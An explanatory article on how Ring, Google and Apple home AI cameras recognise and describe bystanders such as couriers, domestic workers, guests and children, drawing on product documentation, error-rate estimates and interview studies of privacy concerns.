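# How Home AI Cameras Should Treat People Who Never Agreed to Be Analysed

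## What does a home camera assistant do when someone comes to the door?

A home camera assistant is a home camera or video doorbell with AI that recognises people, describes events and answers questions about them. Google, Apple and Amazon's subsidiary Ring all offer one in late 2026, usually through a subscription in addition to the camera's price. It is an example of ambient AI, which runs continuously in a place without anyone asking it to. The householder is the person who owns the account and controls the camera's settings. Anyone else who comes into view is a bystander, whether a stranger on the pavement, a guest, a cleaner or a child who lives in the house.

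A courier brings a parcel to a door with a home camera assistant beside it. Movement on the path makes the camera record a clip, and its software classifies whatever moved as, for example, a person, animal, vehicle or package. Ordinary cameras have done this for years. If face recognition is switched on, the software also looks for a face and computes a faceprint, a list of numbers it can use to match images of the same person. It then compares the courier's faceprint with those of the enrolled faces, which the householder has saved under names.

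The alert sent to the householder's phone depends on the result. *Familiar Faces*, Ring's guide to its face recognition feature, gives the example of a saved friend whose alert reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The courier's face matches no saved face, so the alert reads "New Face at Front Door", and the face goes into a library in the app, where the householder can name it. If the courier had stood too far away or in poor light, the householder would have received only a general alert about a person. Similarly, the app for Google's Nest cameras shows the householder an unfamiliar face with a question about whether they know the person. The householder can save the face, and Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* suggests using a real name or a label like "mail carrier".

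The system then uses a vision-language model, which takes images or video as input and produces text about them, to write a sentence or summary describing what the camera saw. For a visit like this one, the description might be "Person leaving package on porch", an example from Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* (Gemini is Google's family of AI models). The first notification may read only "Person seen", and the fuller description replaces it a little later. If the householder has turned on the microphone, the description can also mention certain sounds, such as footsteps, breaking glass and screaming, but not speech.

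The courier appears again that evening in the Home Brief, Google's summary of the day. Google's advertised sample records that a package and mail arrived and that "someone in a white T-shirt opened the door". The householder can also search for the visit days later, and Google suggests searches such as "Recent delivery", "Unfamiliar visitor" and "When did the dog walker come by?" Answers about an enrolled person are more exact. In Google's advertisement, the householder asks what time their brother Keith was at the front door, and the assistant answers that he was there with a package at 12:02 on Thursday.

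A camera that only records would have captured the same courier and parcel, but it could not have named a person, described behaviour in words, or let the householder search by name or behaviour. To learn when the dog walker came, someone had to watch the footage, and the tedium of doing so gave visitors some unintended protection. Google sells the new service as a way to avoid scrolling through hours of video. The market research firm Parks Associates describes the change as a move from motion alerts towards knowing what happened, where, and which camera recorded it.

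The householder benefits from this. A person at work can find out whether a parcel came, and a son or daughter in another city can check that a parent's carer arrived. Naming faces can even reduce watching, since Ring's owners can silence alerts about their own family's comings and goings. But the same search also works on people who come to the house to do a job. Asking about the dog walker once tells the householder whether the dog has been out, but asking every day produces a record of the walker's hours, which the walker has never seen and may not know exists.

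### The products on sale in late 2026

Jungco (2025) reported in *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* that Ring announced Familiar Faces in September 2025 and began its American rollout that December. The feature is off by default, needs a paid plan or a trial, and holds up to 50 profiles. Ring now offers it in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, and Portland, Oregon, where it cites specific legislation. Ring's AI descriptions come from a separate feature, Video Descriptions. If a householder uses both, the saved names appear in the descriptions as well as in the alerts. Ring's guide to Familiar Faces does not specify whether Video Descriptions is on by default.

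A default is the only setting that can protect a bystander without anybody doing anything. Ring's face recognition is off by default, which is better for a courier than a feature that starts by itself, but the protection is much weaker than the phrase suggests. Once a householder turns on the master switch, face recognition starts on every eligible camera in the household, including any bought later, unless the householder turns it off for that camera. If the switch is still off when a new camera is installed, the app offers to turn it on during set-up. The courier's protection can therefore end when a householder who is busy installing a doorbell accepts the offer without much thought.

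Google launched its version with a new set of Nest cameras, which went on sale on 1 October 2025. Owners of the new devices in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland and Australia got the Gemini features first, and Google promised that other regions would follow in early 2026. The features are now available in 20 countries, most of them European, but also including Japan, Mexico and New Zealand. Descriptions, the Home Brief and video search require the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium, Google's subscription service. They stay off until an adult administrator of the home accepts a set of disclosures. The administrator then chooses which cameras to include.

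Face recognition on Nest cameras predates Gemini and has its own switch. Google explains how to turn it on and off but doesn't state whether it is on by default. Google now also uses body size, clothing colour and other signals to help recognise someone whose face the camera cannot see. Hall (2026) reported this addition in June in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*.

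Apple came last, announcing written descriptions and clip search in June 2026 (Apple, 2026) for cameras that already worked with HomeKit Secure Video, its system for storing footage from other makers' cameras. It released the software on 14 September. The new features require an iCloud+ storage plan of at least two terabytes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026), whereas basic recording needs only 50 gigabytes. In October Apple introduced the Apple Home Collection, a range of accessories that includes three cameras and a video doorbell made by the Korean manufacturer LG. All four recognise familiar faces if the home has an Apple hub, such as a HomePod speaker, and they offer descriptions and search on eligible plans.

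Apple confirmed the range in October on its product page, *Home*, with the words "Coming later". Orders opened on 13 November, and Hackett (2026), in *Select Home Collection Items Now Available*, listed the American prices as $199.95 for the indoor camera, $299.95 for the outdoor camera and $249.95 for the doorbell. These are well above Google's launch prices for its Nest models, which ranged from $99.99 to $179.99. Blake (2026), in *Apple's LG Home Cameras and Doorbell Are Now Up for Order*, reported that the products could also be ordered in Canada, with delivery in December. Apple did not state in its announcement whether face recognition is on by default.

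Hackett expects some of Apple's customers to leave Ring for something more private, and in one sense Apple's system would be more private. Apple encrypts its Home app's data end to end, so neither Apple nor LG can read it, while Ring's Familiar Faces does not work with Ring's end-to-end encryption. This difference is substantial for the householder but matters less for the courier, because the person most likely to look up the courier's visits is the householder, who holds the encryption key.

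### Who the bystanders are

Bystanders did not set up the camera and do not control it. They differ in how easily they can stay out of its view, how often it films them, and what they could lose by objecting.

Passers-by have the most freedom to avoid a doorbell camera. Those who notice it and dislike it can cross the street, and a single walk past reveals little about them. But if the camera's view includes the front door of the neighbour opposite, that neighbour cannot avoid being filmed leaving each morning and coming home each night for as long as both households stay where they are.

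Couriers have to come to the door to do their job. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. Reliable counts of homes with face-recognising cameras are hard to find, but if one door in twenty had the feature switched on (a purely illustrative figure), a driver would meet seven or eight such cameras in a shift. Each would analyse the driver separately, because each household keeps its own library of faces. Amazon has said it has no technical way to list every camera that has detected a given person, which is some reassurance about the company and the police, but none about the individual householder.

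Guests choose to come, and they can ask their host to turn the camera off. Many would find that awkward, and a guest who does not know that the doorbell recognises faces has no reason to ask. People who work inside the home also risk their income, because objecting to the camera means objecting to an employer. LG's indoor camera for Apple shows how easily a designer can overlook these workers. To protect privacy, the camera tilts down and stops monitoring when the first member of the household returns. On that description, a cleaner who works while the family is out would be monitored for the whole shift.

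A live-in carer is in the hardest position of any adult here. They live where they work, so they are still on camera after their shift ends, and leaving means losing both their job and their home. Yet the case for a camera can also be strongest in that house, because the person receiving care may be frail and the family far away.

Children cannot give meaningful consent, and the adult who would normally give it for them may be the householder who wants the camera. In the United States, Google does not let a child under 13 change the face detection settings or open the face library in the Google Home app. These rules cover only the child's use of the app. They do not settle whether the camera should analyse the child's face, or that of a visiting friend whose parents have never heard of the feature.

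Someone who lives in the home can also be a bystander if they have no control over the camera's face recognition. Ring lets only the account owner manage Familiar Faces, so a partner or flatmate with shared access sees the names in alerts but cannot change anything. Google gives all the adults in the home access to the face library.

### Consent from one person, analysis of another

All three companies present these features as the householder's choice. The householder does buy the camera, pick the plan and, with Ring and Google, agree to terms in the app. The central difficulty with home camera assistants is that they also analyse people who have not consented, such as a courier who sees only a doorbell.

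In work on AI assistants, a principal is a party whose instructions the assistant should follow, such as the company that deploys it or the user. A home camera assistant has both kinds of principal. A courier at the door is not a principal and has no way to tell the assistant anything, even though a fair part of what it writes is about couriers.

Ring and Google both make the householder responsible for notice and consent. Ring asks owners to notify the people whose faces they save, and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before the owner turns the feature on. Google tells householders to check their local privacy laws and, where those laws require it, to get a person's permission before saving their face. This advice is sensible for a sister or a regular babysitter, but it fails for a courier, because the software has to examine a face before it can establish that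 the face is unfamiliar. By the time the householder could ask permission to save the face, the software has already analysed it. The householder also can't get consent in advance from couriers, because they don't know who will deliver parcels next month. Proposed class actions against both companies in the United States centre on this analysis of faces before consent.

A householder who wants to respect a visitor's objection has limited means of doing so. Suppose the courier notices the doorbell and objects, and the householder agrees to delete the profile. Ring erases the face data and the images, but warns that the camera can still detect the same person and will add them to the library again as a New Face on their next visit. To keep the courier out of the library permanently, the householder would have to turn off face recognition at that door for everyone, including Chris.

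## How does the system recognise and describe someone it has never been told about?

Face recognition can give a courier someone else's name. The vision-language model writes a description whether or not face recognition finds a match, and that description can be wrong about what the courier did or carried.

### Matching a face

The software first searches the picture for anything that looks like a face, a step called detection. It sometimes mistakes other things for faces at this step. Google lets householders mark a new "face" as not a person, and its examples include a pet, a painting and the television.

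Once the software has found a face, it crops and straightens the image, and a neural network turns it into a faceprint, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs to produce similar faceprints for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people.

In the standard design, the software then calculates a similarity score between the new faceprint and each enrolled one. A common score treats each faceprint as an arrow and is based on the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the highest score reaches the maker's threshold, the system reports that person's name. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.6, and the courier scores 0.35 against the householder's sister, 0.21 against Chris and less against everyone else. No score reaches the threshold,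 so the courier is unmatched. The sister herself might score 0.8, and the alert would then include her name.

With a higher threshold, the camera gives fewer strangers a wrong name but fails to recognise more friends. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* describes the second kind of error, in which the camera mistakes a familiar face for a new one and creates another profile of the same person. The householder then has to merge the two profiles. Bad pictures make both kinds of error more likely. Besides distance and poor light, Ring lists fast movement, masks, sunglasses and helmets among the causes of inaccurate recognition.

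A system that looks for a particular person has to analyse everyone who might be that person, so it cannot skip strangers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to Ring's face recognition feature on this ground before it launched. EFF said the feature would scan people's faces without their consent, including those of canvassers, postal workers, children selling cookies and perhaps some people on the pavement.

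Ring says its sharper cameras can recognise people at three to four metres and its 1080p models at about two. Most passers-by are therefore out of range if the house has a front garden, but not if its door opens straight onto the street. A garden doesn't keep couriers out of range, because they come to the door, and according to Ring's guide, recognition works best on people who walk directly towards the camera.

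### How often a stranger gets the wrong name

Even a very accurate system will sometimes name a stranger, because it makes so many comparisons. Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 wrongly matches a stranger to an enrolled face, and that the householder has enrolled 50 people, the most Ring allows. The stranger avoids a wrong name only if all 50 comparisons come out right, so the chance of a wrong name is

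1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

If 40 strangers a day come within range, the system will give one of them a wrong name about every five days. Forty is a lot for a suburban house but not for a doorbell at a shared entrance. With only ten enrolled faces, the system would make this mistake at the same entrance about every 25 days.

These errors matter most for enrolled people who rarely visit. On the same assumptions, the system mistakes a stranger for each enrolled person about one and a half times a year. That hardly matters for a flatmate who comes home every day. But if a householder has saved a former partner's face to get a warning, and the former partner comes to the door once a year, most alerts with that name would be wrong. Those are also the alerts the householder is most likely to act on.

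The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they are not. If a courier looks like the householder's brother, the system will probably mistake him for the brother on every visit. One household may therefore see the same wrong name repeatedly, while another never sees one.

The makers have not published real error rates that could replace the assumed one. Amazon (2025) told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that Ring tests its face recognition across gender, ethnicity, age and appearance but does not publish detailed results or performance metrics. Google's help pages give no error rate, and there appears to be no published figure for Apple's cameras either. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At one error in 100,000 comparisons, the camera at the busy entrance would give a wrong name about once every 50 days, and at one in 1,000 it would do so about twice a day.

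### What happens to an unmatched face

Ring and Amazon have given different periods for how long Ring's feature keeps a face that nobody has named. In written answers to EFF's questions, Ring (2025) said it removed an unnamed profile if the person did not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring’s new facial recognition feature* reported this as up to six months. Later in November 2025, Amazon told Markey that Ring removes the data for unnamed faces after 30 days.

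Ring's current guide gives a 30-day limit for a New Face that the cameras do not recognise again. The 180-day limit applies to the whole library, which Ring deletes if the cameras have recognised nobody for that long. For a courier who comes to the door once, the limit as of late 2026 is therefore 30 days. Deleting the faceprint does not delete video that clearly shows the courier's face.

The 30-day limit protects occasional visitors quite well, but it does very little for people whose work brings them back, such as a weekly courier, because each recognition restarts the 30 days. Amazon left this condition out of its letter. To recognise the courier on a second visit, the system must have kept the faceprint from the first and compared the two. The courier then has a lasting profile at that house, even though nobody has given it a name.

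Ring can keep named faces even longer. They stay until the householder deletes them or until the cameras have recognised nobody in the library for 180 days, when Ring deletes the whole library. A nanny who left three years ago can therefore stay in it for as long as the cameras keep recognising the family. Even if the householder turns the feature off or cancels the subscription, Ring keeps the library until 180 days after the last recognition.

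Google's general policy sets no comparable time limit. Nest lists the face library among the data it keeps until the user deletes the data or the account. Householders can delete one profile or the entire library, but they have to remember to do it.

Companies also differ in where they process and store face data. Ring analyses faces in Amazon's cloud and stores the encrypted profiles there. Google's practice depends on the camera. Newer Nest models, which householders set up in the Google Home app, keep face data in their internal memory. Google uses the cloud for what it calls "cleanup" but does not store their face data there. Older models that use the Nest app store face data in the cloud, as do the onn cameras that Walmart sells for use with Google Home.

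For a bystander, one clear advantage of storing faceprints on the camera is that a breach of the company's servers would not expose a central store of them. Biometric Update points out that people can't reset a face the way they can a password. A courier has no practical way to tell where a particular camera stores faceprints, since two Nest cameras of different ages may handle the same face differently.

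### When no face is visible

Until recently, a visitor who wore a hood or faced away from the camera usually appeared in an alert only as a person. Google has weakened that protection by using body size and clothing as clues to identity. According to the company, quoted in Schoon's *Google Home finally has a plan to fix Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’*, these signals reduce "missed or incorrect identifications" of family members. Schoon uses Nest cameras daily and thought the existing feature worked poorly, so there was a real problem to fix.

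Google does not explain how it combines the signals, but an example shows how they could help. A camera sees the householder's son leave in a blue coat with his face in view. Ten minutes later it sees someone of the same build in a blue coat, from behind, so the son is a reasonable guess. That guess is weaker the next day, when he may be wearing something else. Clothing is a particularly poor guide to people in uniform. Two drivers from the same delivery firm wear the same jacket and may well be the same size. If the householder has saved one as "mail carrier", the system could give that label to the other.

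Newer Nest cameras store these extra signals in the same internal memory as the face data. The camera can therefore hold a record of a person's build and clothes as well as their face, which is more than the name "face recognition" suggests.

### How a model turns video into a sentence

A vision-language model can describe someone without identifying them. It usually starts with a sample of still frames, because processing every frame would be slow and expensive. One part of the model converts each frame into lists of numbers that represent shapes, objects and their positions. A language model takes these numbers and an instruction, such as a request for a short description of the event, and writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one as a likely continuation, given the frames and the words so far.

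A model that looks at only some frames of a video can miss an action between them. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can take in video at one frame per second, so a courier who spends eight seconds at the door becomes eight still pictures. One may show the courier holding a parcel and the next the parcel on the mat, with no picture of the courier putting it down. The model still writes that a person left a package, and it is almost certainly right. Inferring an action this way is riskier when a visitor bends over a parcel that is already there, because a few stills may not show whether the visitor was reading the label or picking the parcel up.

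The model also fills gaps with details that usually appear together. It learned to describe pictures partly from captions written by people, who usually add details the picture does not show. They write "a postman delivering letters" when the picture shows a man in a blue jacket holding some paper. A model trained on such captions tends to add a role for the person, a purpose for the movement and a name for the object. A long thin object in a garden is usually a tool, so the model is likely to call it a "garden tool" even when the image is too unclear to tell. Unless the maker adds a separate check, the system does not compare each finished claim with the video.

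Makers can reduce the guessing by asking for vaguer descriptions, such as "someone in a white T-shirt" in Google's advertising. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger, but less useful to a householder who wants to know whether the plumber came. Li (2025) reported in *Gemini for Home camera updates improve Familiar Face, animal detection, more* that a December update improved how Google's Home Brief describes people without a recognised face and added detail to descriptions of longer videos.

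Sound gives the model more information. In *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, Sharma (2026) reported in November that Google had added sounds, including sirens and gunshots, to event descriptions and to searches of camera history. The camera describes a sound only if something visible, such as a person or vehicle, has already triggered the recording. This avoids an alert for every siren in the neighbourhood, but it also means many sounds will appear in a description of whoever was in view. Because a microphone picks up noise from outside the picture, the sound of a neighbour's window breaking could be described in the same sentence as a courier on the path.

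### How often the descriptions are wrong

Reviewers found mistakes soon after Google launched the feature. When 9to5Google tested it at home, Gemini sometimes described the same event in different ways. While the reviewer was using a leaf blower, the description changed halfway through to a rake. The same review reported a more serious failure from The Verge's home test in November 2025, when the homeowner carried a shotgun past a camera and Gemini labelled the gun a "garden tool". Gemini also left a knife out of its summary.

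In these errors, the model failed to recognise a weapon, rather than mistaking a harmless object such as a courier's scanner for one. They harmed nobody at the door, but they would matter a great deal to a householder who had bought the camera for security. The 9to5Google reviewer noticed that Gemini was often vague about objects it could not identify, so a tendency towards cautious wording may explain part of the failure. These were a few incidents in two homes, and Google has since updated the software. They show that such errors happen, but not how often.

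The best recent measurement comes from British police body cameras, a harder setting. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested AI systems on 27 recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each system listed the events in a recording, with times and the roles of the people involved, and the researchers checked whether the footage supported each event. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events reported by the best system, which combined several models. The figure was 14.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.7% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 29.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

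Those figures overstate how often the system made events up. Another AI model did most of the checking, and it counted partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported. When people checked a sample of 100 events, they put 25 in the unsupported group, but ten of those were only partly supported or uncertain. The automatic checker agreed with the people on 96 of the 100, but the sample is too small to show how often it accepts a false event.

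Adding sound made little difference to the share of unsupported events. Without its audio component, the best system left 13.9% of events unsupported, nearly the same share as with it, but found fewer of the events that did happen. Google's new sound descriptions may therefore catch more of what happens at a door without making the sentences more trustworthy.

A doorbell camera should be an easier case than a police camera because it stays still and most visits are short and uneventful. Most of the police recordings came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents, and all the systems did worse on long recordings and on those with a lot of shouting. The researchers call the collection a stress test. The results therefore don't show that one in seven descriptions from a home camera is false.

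But a busy doorbell produces far more descriptions than anyone will check. If only 2% of them contained an unsupported claim, about a seventh of the lowest rate in the police study, a camera producing 40 descriptions a day would still make five or six such claims a week. Householders can guard against errors by comparing an alarming alert with the clip, but few will do this for an ordinary alert, since the description is meant to save them from watching. The errors also reach the Home Brief, which covers the same events and where 9to5Google found the same problems.

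How models come to judge a visitor suspicious, and whether race affects that judgement, is a separate problem from these factual errors.

### Building a profile without a name

A single description of a stranger, such as "Person with a small brown dog leaves by side gate", could fit almost anyone. But if the system writes something similar at about ten past twelve every weekday for two months, and other entries mention a green jacket and a red car, the records together describe one person's working hours, car and usual clothes. The householder knows who walks the dog, so they can identify the person even if the system never records a name.

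Google has made this kind of joining easier. In release notes from May, Google (2026) said its voice assistant can combine camera history with facts the householder has saved, such as "our nanny's name is Alice". When the householder asks when the nanny came home, the assistant may look for a face saved as Alice. Later that month, Google let householders use camera events to trigger other devices. Its examples included a red BMW entering the driveway and a named person getting out of a car. This is convenient for the householder, but it connects Alice's face, job and hours, and the householder can get the result by asking aloud.

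Models are good at making such connections when the evidence is clear. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. In some tasks, models had to judge whether two images showed the same person. In others, they had to connect a face to a place and then to an identity. The paper treats a private detail as a minor risk, ε, until someone can link it to a person, and as a much larger risk, λ, once a model has made the link. On this view, the dog walker's green jacket matters only when it helps to tie the entries together. This somewhat understates the risk of single details, since one clip of a carer in tears could do harm by itself, but it describes the slow accumulation of ordinary records well.

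Many models made the links reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.5% across the linking and inference tasks, and 89% on the English tasks that asked it to match known details to the right person. Size made little difference. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 87.1%, and a version eight times larger scored 87.4%. Keeping the analysis inside the home would therefore not prevent the system from building profiles.

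OpenAI's GPT-5 looked much safer, with an overall score of 46%, but mainly because it refused about 45% of the tasks. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time. It was able to make the links, but its training often stopped it from doing so. Google advertises that a home camera assistant can say when the dog walker came, so refusals of this kind are unlikely to protect the dog walker unless the maker decides that some questions should go unanswered.

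The test does not show how well a home system would do with real footage. Its invented people came with clear images and explicit identifiers such as faces, names and fingerprints, while a doorbell camera gets poor angles and bad light. Sun and colleagues also left out long-term interaction, but this may make the task easier in a home. The same few people keep coming back at similar times and for similar reasons, and the system has months of records in which to find them.

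## What do workers, guests, neighbours and children object to?

Many bystanders interviewed by researchers accept some cameras. They object mainly to what other people do with the footage and to having no say in the matter. Domestic workers describe both problems in detail, because they spend whole shifts, and sometimes nights, in view of someone else's cameras.

### Domestic workers and cameras that interpret

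*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain, which lasted 74 minutes on average. All of them regularly encountered an AI camera or smart speaker in an employer's home and used one in their own. All 18 were concerned about cameras that collected personal information, monitored their work and intruded on their daily lives. The title comes from a worker who compared the cameras to the all-seeing eye in *The Lord of the Rings*.

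Some workers distinguished between a camera that records and one that interprets. Live-in workers were particularly uneasy about crying detection, which they feared employers would use to measure how quickly they responded to a crying baby. One woman said the camera had turned to face her while she was holding a crying baby, and that it seemed to be "watching what kind of person I am, not just what I do". A more accurate detector would not remove this worry, because its log might correctly record four minutes of crying but omit that the carer was lifting an older child out of the bath.

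Workers also worried about the data they would leave behind. The same woman found that an employer's smart speaker still held a previous worker's name, and she wondered whether it would also keep a record of her habits and routines. Ring's library of named faces raises a similar concern because it can outlast a nanny's job by years.

He and colleagues did not interview employers or inspect any devices, so they cannot tell how often employers actually judge carers by crying alerts. In the harshest account, a Filipino nanny saw someone slap a colleague after their employer had spotted the colleague on camera using her phone. When the employer later demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once. Some of her experiences may have happened outside Britain, because the researchers converted the pay in a contract she described from another currency.

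### Why a worker's agreement can mean little

Consent justifies monitoring only if the person could have borne the consequences of refusing. Several of the British workers felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive cameras because they might lose their income, put their visa at risk or end up on an agency's blacklist. He et al. conclude that such consent is "largely nominal".

The agencies that place domestic workers add to the problem. One worker said many of them charge 20% to 30% of a worker's first month's salary, yet listen mainly to the employers. Another asked for privacy training and learned that the service didn't include it. Contracts often used vague terms such as "CCTV" or "security systems", which could cover a camera with sound detection. A worker who signs such a contract may not know that the camera will analyse anything.

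Some workers managed to negotiate. One persuaded an employer to move a camera from the bedroom to the living room, and said that "telling them your concerns sometimes works". Other employers refused even to turn a camera, citing security. A worker's privacy therefore depended on how reasonable the employer was.

Dependence is more extreme in Jordan, where migrant domestic workers need their employer's written approval to resign, change jobs or leave the country. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, and Jordan introduced a data protection law between the two rounds. The interviewees were workers, households, officials, labour law experts and activists, and 16 took part both times. In 2022 households mostly defended their cameras as a safety measure, but by 2025 they also appealed to the law.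 One employer said, "The law does not say we cannot use cameras."

Over the same period, the workers moved from occasionally objecting towards adapting their behaviour. A part-time nurse told the researchers, "I cannot say anything." He was Jordanian, so the rules that tie migrant workers to an employer did not apply to him, but he apparently kept quiet because he needed the job. A maid from Bangladesh worked in a home whose only smart device was a baby camera. Nobody had asked her about it, and although it was there to protect the baby, she felt that someone was always checking how fast she cleaned and how long she paused.

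This is weak evidence that the law caused the change. Albayaydh and colleagues interviewed only eight workers in the first round and seven in the second, including four who took part in both, and households acquired more devices over the same three years. An activist in the study said that "what appears as acceptance is often survival," and the interviews still show that an employer cannot treat silence as agreement.

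Earlier interviews in the United States found more varied opinions. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues spoke to 25 nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies. Most of the nannies were comfortable with smart speakers and televisions, which had purposes unrelated to them, but were divided over indoor cameras, which were often meant to monitor them. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) found that nannies' attitudes often depended on how employers used the footage and whether a camera was likely to worsen a difficult relationship. The two papers appear to draw on the same 25 nannies, so they are probably not independent evidence.

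The nannies may not stay relaxed about speakers. Several of the British workers in 2026 worried about them because newer ones keep a history of conversations that an employer can consult. A software update can make a device that previously kept no record of a nanny start keeping one.

Electronic Specifier's *Smart home devices used to monitor domestic workers raise safety concerns* describes a study of 26 domestic workers and five recruitment agencies in China that found similar unease. Employers used the devices to monitor performance, and the constant feeling of being watched affected the workers. Research in Hong Kong, summarised by He and colleagues, found that cameras meant to keep people safe can erode a carer's trust and affect the quality of care, which gives the householder a selfish reason to take the carer's objections seriously.

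### Monitoring that workers accept

Many of the British workers also saw advantages in cameras. Footage could show that they had done their job well and settle a disagreement if a child remembered an incident differently. Some accepted cameras in hallways as a reasonable safety measure. One worker, whose employer was a government official with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, felt "100% secure" there.

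Workers were most comfortable where the employer had explained the cameras and agreed limits on their use. One worker wanted a break area that no device could monitor without the worker's consent. Most families would give up very little by agreeing to this, since they can monitor the front door and the nursery without filming the room where the nanny eats lunch.

In a separate British study that He and colleagues cite, migrant domestic workers gave higher priority to government surveillance and online harassment than to monitoring by their employers, so the employer's camera is not necessarily a worker's main privacy concern.

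The same people can also see cameras from the householder's side. One worker's family used home camera footage to complain to a delivery company that had left a parcel in a cardboard envelope out in heavy rain. The complaint was fair, and it also shows the power that customers with cameras have over couriers.

### Couriers and the customer as supervisor

Nguyen and Zelickson interviewed delivery drivers and doorbell owners across the United States for *At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), a study for the research group Data & Society. They focused on Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver in their own cars as independent contractors. Nguyen told Marketplace that the drivers always noticed the camera and that some changed their behaviour (*What the era of “doorbell surveillance” means for delivery drivers*, 2022). They waved without knowing whether anyone was home, put parcels down more gently, and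 pointed to where they had left them. One apologised to the camera for knocking something over.

Some drivers were glad to see a camera. They drive alone to unfamiliar houses in unmarked cars, and one had met a homeowner who came out with a gun. Footage could help a driver after an attack or a false accusation of theft. But the householder controls the recording, so a driver may have to ask the customer who accused them for the evidence. Several Black drivers also felt that neighbours watched them more closely because of their race, and a camera could add to that scrutiny as well as protect them.

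The owners were often open about using their doorbells to supervise drivers. On days when a parcel was due, one woman opened her app three to five times or more and watched the driver. Others told drivers where to put the parcel. Owners also reported drivers to the retailer, and one complained that a driver had treated a package "with disrespect". They also posted clips on sites such as Nextdoor, or went to the police when they thought they had seen a crime.

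Nguyen and Zelickson call this "boss behavior". According to VICE's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers*, they argue that Amazon has turned the cost of supervising deliveries into revenue, since customers buy the cameras and do the supervising themselves. The argument is persuasive when customers monitor workers' manners and speed, but less so when they watch for theft. Customers have an ordinary interest in knowing whether a parcel arrived, whichever company made the doorbell.

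These interviews took place before AI descriptions became common. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a more recent study of food delivery couriers, examines what happens when customers judge workers through software instead of watching them. The couriers had learned from repeated complaints which patterns on the tracking screen made customers anxious. One said the riskiest were standing still for a long time and waiting near the drop-off point. When either was about to happen, the courier would "move a bit" or contact the customer in advance, even though moving did not help the delivery.

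A home camera assistant could create similar pressure but give couriers less chance to respond. Food couriers know roughly what a customer sees in the delivery app because customers keep making the same complaints. A parcel driver who stops on a path to check the house number cannot know whether the alert will mention the pause or how it will describe it. Waving may reassure someone watching live, but it will do little for someone who reads only the alert "Person leaving package on porch".

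### Guests and neighbours

Guests may not know what there is to object to. In *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 49 apps, 36 of which could operate cameras, and found little in the apps or their privacy policies that addressed visitors or neighbours. In practice, a guest who wants to know what a system collects has to ask the host, who may not know either.

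A review of earlier research found that a bystander's relationship with the owner strongly affects how they feel about the devices. People who do not know the owner, such as temporary visitors, are often uneasy, while close friends and relatives tend to worry less about how the owner uses their data. Trust in a friend is a sensible reason to relax about footage that only the friend will see, but less so about face recognition, which the friend may have turned on without much thought.

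Other studies suggest that owners don't tell bystanders everything they want to know. Research cited in He and colleagues' British study found that owners are more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their devices than to tell family or friends. Domestic workers may therefore be the least informed, even though they have the most to lose. People are also often more concerned about video in other people's homes than in their own, which suggests that a householder's own comfort is a poor guide to a guest's.

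Researchers hear less from neighbours when they study a dispute through the camera's owner. Tan, Wong and colleagues, for example, interviewed 14 home camera owners about how they used the devices and the tensions this caused with other people. Owners can be considerate, and some of the British domestic workers had turned their own cameras away from neighbouring homes. But a neighbour who wanted to check the angle would still need to ask to see the app.

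### People who cannot see the camera

All of this assumes that the bystander has noticed a camera. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 90 visually impaired adults, 50 of them completely blind, and 96 sighted adults. Participants read 12 scenarios involving phones, smart glasses and security cameras. In every scenario, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell that a camera was in use. Similar proportions of the sighted group said they could at least sometimes tell, except when the camera was in glasses.

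The two groups nevertheless gave similar comfort ratings overall. Interviews with 16 of the visually impaired respondents suggest that their ratings reflect low expectations of privacy rather than a lack of concern. Eleven expected little privacy even in sensitive situations, and seven had more or less given up trying to protect it. One said that if you are unaware of a camera, "you can't form an opinion about it". Some constantly monitored their own appearance and behaviour in case a camera was there.

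Asking the owner only partly solves the problem. A blind participant said she could ask someone to turn a camera off but could not check whether they had. Another, with low vision, avoided raising the subject because she did not trust her eyes. A polite guest who says nothing about the doorbell may be in the same position. Nine of the 16 participants wanted an audible or vibrating signal when a camera was nearby.

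Visually impaired respondents in Zhao and colleagues' study were most comfortable with security cameras in a museum, which scored 4.41 out of 5. A colleague's security camera on the next desk scored only 2.53. All 16 interviewees were more open to cameras belonging to organisations or buildings than to those belonging to individuals, partly because they felt more targeted by a personal camera. Zhao and colleagues did not ask about doorbells, but a doorbell is a security device that belongs to an individual, so a visitor may feel about it more as they would about the camera on the desk.

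### Children in a monitored home

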